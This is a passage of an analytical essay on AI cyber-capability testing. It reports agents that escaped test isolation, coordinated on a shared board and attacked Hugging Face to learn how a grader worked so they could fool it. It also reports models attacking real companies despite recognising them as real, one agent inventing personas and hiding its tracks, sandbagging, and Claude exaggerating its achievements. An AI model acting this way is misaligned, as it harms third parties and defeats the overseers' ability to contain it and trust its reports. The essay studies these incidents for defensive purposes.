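| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% |
| Each of the other six | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was right, because another AI model was inventing the responses. For the same reason, the 89% is weaker evidence about cyber ranges such as Zero Energy, where commands run on real operating systems and there are fewer inconsistencies to notice. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that Astra sometimes pointed out real flaws in a simulation and sometimes described flaws that did not exist.

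The two kinds of suspicion could distort a result in opposite directions. A model may carry out an attack it would refuse against a real company if it thinks the target is imaginary, or refuse an attack it would otherwise attempt if it suspects a test of its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Anthropic models broke the rules less often because of better training or because they had become better at recognising the test. Mythos 5, which broke the rules most often, considered the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked about it afterwards.

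A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a bigger problem for measuring skill than a model simply knowing that a task is an exercise. Evaluators often tell the model that it is in a capture-the-flag contest, which may encourage it to try hard.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can do this, not that it tends to do so without being told.

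Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another study found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Some models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour without mentioning it, so a search through their reasoning would miss these cases.

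So far, there is much more evidence of models cheating to succeed in cyber tests than of models choosing to fail them, so the most important check on a high score is whether the model took shortcuts. For a low score, an evaluator would first want to rule out a small budget, a weak harness or a refusal. But if a model could reliably hide its ability, more runs would narrow the confidence interval without revealing that ability, because the model could hold back in every run.

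## Can the tests be kept away from real systems?

When a model cheats in a test, it usually spoils only the score, but in July and August 2026 developers and evaluators disclosed several cases in which models taking cyber tests had acted against real companies and people. OpenAI's models reached the internet by breaking through the barriers around their test. Irregular had left its environment connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had connected its ranges on purpose.

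### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-building tasks, with reduced safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), each agent was instructed to attack its target through one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Their only link to the outside was an internal service for installing software packages.

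The isolation failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in that service that gave them internet access. About 1,200 agents also used the service as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had already worked out what their flags must be, but they expected a grader to check how they had obtained them as well. OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked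 so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and login details. They also used four accounts on other companies' services and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

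Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Because Hugging Face discovered and reported the incident first, a publicity stunt is hard to believe, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one.

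OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response to the crash did not realise that agents had been communicating through the service.

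OpenAI has since shut down the research model, begun building more isolated test environments and restricted internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

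### Irregular's misconfigured environment

The machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet, so no model had to break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's models were looking for a flag and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company's prompt also set no limits on where to look.

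For one scenario, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, but that in a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain instead. OpenAI confirms that one of its models exploited a real website in this way. Meta's case is less well documented. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta has confirmed that a misconfiguration gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's systems.

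Anthropic looked for cases in which a model had broken into real systems only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, affecting three organisations.

| Anthropic model | Runs | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details from the company with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
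| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen login details | Suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before the review. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

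The companies' accounts do not entirely agree. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The open internet connection could explain all three incidents, but the matching name explains only the first. The full extent is also unclear, because Irregular would not tell Martin (2026) whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

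Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Irregular says invented names need to be checked again before each run, because anyone can register a matching domain at any time. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

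### AISI's open ranges

AISI's prompt limited attacks to the simulated networks but set no rules for using the internet and did not forbid deception. AISI ran seven models on two ranges and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left online, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often either model would act out of scope on its own.

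In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

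AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. It was not monitoring the agents' behaviour as the tests ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October. By December, it had published results from Zero Energy, which Kovacs covers in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

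### Realism makes failures more serious

Evaluators allow internet access and switch off safeguards to make tests more realistic, and Irregular argues that some scenarios are pointless without a connection. These choices also remove protections that might stop a model from harming outsiders. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. A test of maximum capability may therefore put a model in the conditions where it is most likely to misbehave, so the test needs stronger barriers than an ordinary product.

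One compromise is to block the internet except for a short list of approved services, but each one is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents escaped through the only approved service they could reach. In a separate case described by ComplexDiscovery, the testing firm Frontier Security had left GitHub reachable so that its system could install software. Kimi K3 used GitHub to download the answers, which spoiled the test but harmed nobody.

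Evaluators can also put the necessary tools inside the range and disconnect it from the internet. Two models solved Zero Energy without internet access, so a difficult and informative test does not always need a connection. But such a test can't measure how well a model finds help online, and AISI would have to judge whether measuring that is worth the risk of a connection.

Monitoring is difficult because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the behaviour it has asked models for. It typically runs thousands of simulations within two or three days, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If a monitor caught every out-of-scope run but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would have to sort through about 100 false alarms to find one real incident in 10,000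 runs.

Checking where a model connects is easier than judging whether its behaviour looks malicious. If a range is meant to be sealed, any connection to an outside company is a fault, however harmless it looks. This check would probably have caught Irregular's problem early. It would have helped AISI less, because AISI allowed its agents to visit GitHub and would have had to examine what they did there.

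### Did the models know their targets were real?

An agent that knows it is exceeding its task and continues anyway is a more serious problem than one that mistakes a real company for a simulated one, because better information can correct only the mistake.

The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence that agents knowingly went out of scope. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on to get a solution. Another hesitated to attack real infrastructure, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, although some others refused on ethical grounds.

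That 90% does not describe the models in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the ones that found the board had usually been given impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

In the Irregular cases, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's models made an honest mistake at the start, since they had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This seems fair for the research model, which stopped when it understood the situation, although Anthropic says even that model went further than it should have. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and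 continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, even when real machines began installing the package. Its belief was apparently sincere, but it also allowed the attack to continue. Anthropic sees signs that newer models respond better but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this. OpenAI says its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. The public evidence about Meta's model does not settle the question.

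AISI calls its evidence mixed. The Mythos 5 agent tried to make its activity look harmless, which suggests that it expected real people to object, but an agent acting out a fictional break-in might do the same. Some runs had faulty prompts that made the task look impossible within its scope. These prompts are only part of the explanation, because agents also went outside the scope in runs with correct instructions.

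Accurate prompts and unique company names should reduce honest mistakes. They would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face despite doubting whether they were allowed to. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits, which is the safer assumption in both situations.

### New standards

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and tells them to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. It recommends single-use infrastructure, clear statements of what is out of bounds, and a strict list of permitted connections. It also covers how to preserve evidence, when to restart and whom to notify.

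The document defines a "control incident" by what an agent does without instruction, so an action would still count if the agent mistakenly believed the target was simulated. It also recommends that organisations set criteria for near-misses. Under such a system, what OpenAI's team saw in May would have counted as at least a near-miss, and a report of it might have reached the people who later restarted the tests.

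The Australian government followed in November with guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which advises evaluators to use short-lived credentials and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, the main things that kept AISI's agents within scope once they were online.

Irregular said it would publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI agreed to take part, but the paper does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including who approves internet access, how testers handle credentials and when they must stop a run.

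## What does a result say about real attacks and about release?

Evaluators accept the risks of these tests because the results are meant to help organisations decide how to protect themselves and help developers decide whether and how to release a model.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy show that the model can find and carry out an attack on that network when it uses AISI's harness and its cyber safeguards are off. Predicting a break-in at a real company would require considering several other factors.

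| In a real attack | Likely effect on the attacker's chances |
|---|---|
| Somebody has to want the attack and set the model up for it | Lower, since a model in a range always has a goal |
| The public version's safeguards are on | Lower, unless the attacker gets round them or has a model without any |
| Defenders watch the network and respond | Lower, by an amount that depends on how fast they act |
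| The network is larger and messier | Either way: there is more to search, but also more forgotten machines |
| Employees use the network | Probably higher, because people can be tricked, although they may also notice something odd |
| The company uses cloud services | Unclear: there are more ways in, but ranges seldom test the skills involved |

Suppose an attacker already has a model that gets into a typical company from outside half the time, finds a route to the customer records in 80% of the companies it enters, and finishes before anyone stops it in 40% of those. Its chance of success at each company is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16%, far below the 100% it might score on a range. But if the attacker tries 30 such companies, they can expect to succeed at about five. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of a success on Zero Energy, all 30 would cost about $5,000.

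These figures are invented, and individual companies could differ widely from the 16% average. A company with good defences might be nearly safe, while a neglected one is almost certain to be compromised.

A failure supports weaker conclusions than a success, because it shows only that one set-up did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, yet it was one of the two models behind the break-in at Hugging Face. It worked there alongside many agents running the other model, so the break-in is not evidence of what it could do alone. But a company would have been wrong to take the model's failures on the range as reassurance that it could not contribute to a real attack.

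Failures are more useful for comparing models. When one model fails every attempt and another succeeds every time under the same conditions, the second is clearly better at that task.

### A floor under what?

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and this is true of the models' abilities, since a model that has done something 12 times can do it.

The phrase doesn't establish a minimum success rate for the models against real companies. Nobody was responding to alerts on Zero Energy, so a model with a perfect score there could still have a low success rate in a network where someone does. Because of the router error, all the runs also started with access to internal systems, so they set no minimum for breaking in from outside. Other conditions, such as having no internet access and no careless employees, made the test harder. No one has measured whether the range was easier or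 harder than reality overall.

### FrontierCyber, a check against real products

The designers of a range decide how hard it will be, even if they plant no attack path. FrontierCyber largely avoids this problem because its targets are phones, databases and other products that someone else built. Irregular specifies the product and its settings, an objective such as reading a protected file, and the model's access, tools and time. The model has to find its own way to the objective. This is a stricter test than finding a flaw, because the flawed code may never run in normal use, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

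GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges, or 10%. Even a low success rate can matter, because a single flaw in a popular product can endanger everyone who uses it. The model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit it. Another flaw, in several current phone models, let a malicious app read and change files belonging to other apps.

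GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of these flaws, so Irregular does not consider finding them a new threshold. If the safeguards on the two models were equally strong, holding back GPT-5.6 Sol would have done little to keep this ability from attackers.

On a later version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular breaks the results down by how hard it had expected the challenges to be.

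| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. If the predictions were accurate, success rates would fall from each row to the next. Irregular does not give the number of challenges at each level, so chance may explain part of this discrepancy. For now, it is difficult to infer a level of danger from a success rate on "hard" challenges.

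Most of FrontierCyber's published examples involve one product rather than a whole network, and no security team is watching. Some defences may also be turned off. For example, GPT-6 Astra exploited a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that confines web pages. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser, where the sandbox is on. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

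### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real attacks provide another check on test results. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls this the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which a leading model was a core operator.

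The human attackers chose the objectives and set rough limits. They connected Claude Code to well-known open-source security tools, and the model surveyed networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data. The attackers' software split the work into thousands of small requests, each resembling one that a company's own security staff might make. A safeguard that checks one request at a time would have been unlikely to block them.

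Claude regularly exaggerated its achievements, claiming access it did not have and treating public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign down. A range scored by flags does not measure this delay, because evaluators can ignore a false claim that a spy would have to investigate.

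Irregular's two accounts of the campaign differ in emphasis. In the first, the model "quietly runs most of the intrusion end to end". In the second, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the model assists a skilled team that keeps control of targeting, verification and key decisions. Both could be accurate if the model carried out most of the steps while people made most of the important choices.

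Whether tests had anticipated the campaign depends on which tests. Scores on single skills had been rising quickly. The best result on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and success on Irregular's hardest private tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. But Irregular published these figures after the campaign was public, so they are not a prediction.

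Tests of long attacks gave much less alarming results. When Irregular announced its CyScenarioBench scenarios, no model had solved any of them. Irregular explained that models could write correct commands but struggled to follow a plan over thousands of steps, keep track of a network and recover from dead ends. This was about right as a forecast of whether a model could run an espionage campaign alone, since GTG-1002 needed people to set its direction and check its work. But models were already useful to spies despite failing these tests.

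The *Incalmo* experiments of the same year came closest to predicting what happened. Expert-written software made the same model far more successful in those experiments, and GTG-1002's operators also put their effort into the software around the model. To estimate the danger from groups like this one, evaluators would need to compare a skilled team using the model with an equally skilled team without it.

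### How results enter release decisions

OpenAI makes its release decisions under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has two relevant levels. Under the 2025 version, a model has High cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI gives two conditions for the top level, Critical, and a model needs to meet only one:

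- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 went to a small group of trusted partners in June because the US government had asked for a limited start. The wider launch followed in July, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three versions High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

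OpenAI's published evidence for this rating came mainly from benchmarks and expert-led tests on real software, not from ranges. Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

Those results do not clearly meet the first condition. It refers to "many" systems and no human intervention, while OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system and does not explain how much the experts guided the model. In Irregular's tests, the model had no success against fully hardened targets, which also suggests that it is near the threshold rather than far above it. Rating the model Critical was still sensible, because an unnecessary Critical rating causes some delay, whereas a missed one could give criminals a powerful tool.

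Zero Energy later provided evidence on the second condition. According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support the Critical rating because the models, given a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. That judgment depends partly on whether the target counts as hardened, since experts had reviewed the network's design but some of its Windows protections were off.

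The range result probably did not determine OpenAI's rating. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched that model on 17 November with a Critical rating, the same rating it had given the model's predecessor more than two months earlier. AISI's test is more valuable as an independent check, because OpenAI otherwise rates its own products.

A Critical rating does not stop a release. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI holds that strong enough safeguards can reduce the risk of even a Critical model to an acceptable level. The release decision therefore depends on how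 well the safeguards work, which tests like Zero Energy are designed not to measure.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker may succeed more often than the remaining 8.5% suggests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. OpenAI also has classifiers that can block a request the model accepts, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

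OpenAI also has to guard against the model attacking someone without being asked. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its defences. It then gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Astra is unusually quick to suspect a simulation, which may explain part of the difference.

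OpenAI released the model in stages. The public got a version that refuses much of the riskier cyber work, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks too. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and other defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI similarly limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users and still monitors its use. According to Thesis9, the company told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested.

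Other developers have set different rules. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a "critical capability level" for models that give substantial help to cyber attackers, with early-warning tests for models approaching it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold that year and listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating. The same range result could therefore have triggered set procedures at Google DeepMind and a case-by-case judgement at Anthropic.

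### The response of Britain's cyber agency

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh, appeared on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the post in detail. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

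The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. This claim is modest, since the agency does not say how large that proportion is, and it follows fairly naturally from the test. If a model can take over a network that experts designed to resist attack, it can plausibly take over a neglected one. The NCSC is most concerned about networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also expects that defenders could probably detect the models' attacks.

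The NCSC advises organisations to redo any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. It says they should remove systems from the internet where possible, patch the rest within hours, and replace those they cannot patch or monitor. It also recommends stronger logins, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents. The agency acknowledges that little of this is new.

The advice gives first priority to internet-facing systems, although Zero Energy provided almost no evidence about them because the models started with internal access. The advice still makes sense, since keeping a model out matters more if it can take over a network once inside.

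Patching within hours will not always be enough. In the FrontierCyber challenge where GPT-5.6 Sol got its lead from a bug fix, the model had a working attack five hours after the developers merged the fix. Irregular reports that the fix reached users in a release four days later. Even a company that installed the release immediately would have been exposed for most of those four days, so it would also have needed a way to detect and contain an intruder.

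The NCSC also expects restrictions on access to become less useful soon. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. A developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model or cut off their access, and users can often remove its safeguards. Staged release therefore mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

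### Do undefended ranges overstate the danger?

AISI and the NCSC see a step change in what models can do. The main objection is that an attack on an unmonitored network reveals little about an attack on a company that is watching for intruders. In a version of this argument, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that brute-force attacks by models that can work for long periods "would be caught pretty easily" in "any defended environment".

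Matin was speaking about much weaker models, but later evidence partly supports the point. Irregular's evasion scores have stayed near 50% while other skills improved, and defender agents kept attackers out completely in some experiments. AISI accepts that Zero Energy does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

Those who see a step change can reply that detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Many companies have no one on duty at night. If an attack started at 6 p.m. and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, it would finish before 9:30 the next morning. If it took only as long as the model's best run, it would finish before midnight. Thesis9 also points to the pace of progress, reporting that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown.

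The trend is a weaker argument than it seems, because it comes mostly from tests that do not penalise models for activity that defenders could detect. But sceptics cannot assume that every company is a "defended environment".

On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. He also reported a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September.

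The agency gave no figure in that report, and some of the rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Its description of the attacks gives each side some support. AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, as people who see a step change had warned. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. Many attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they probably did not need the research skills that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

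A more direct test would be to run Zero Energy again with a professional security team on duty, around the clock in some runs and only during office hours in others. If the team contained the models in nearly every round-the-clock run, the sceptics would be right about companies that can afford round-the-clock cover. The office-hours runs would show how much danger remains for everyone else.
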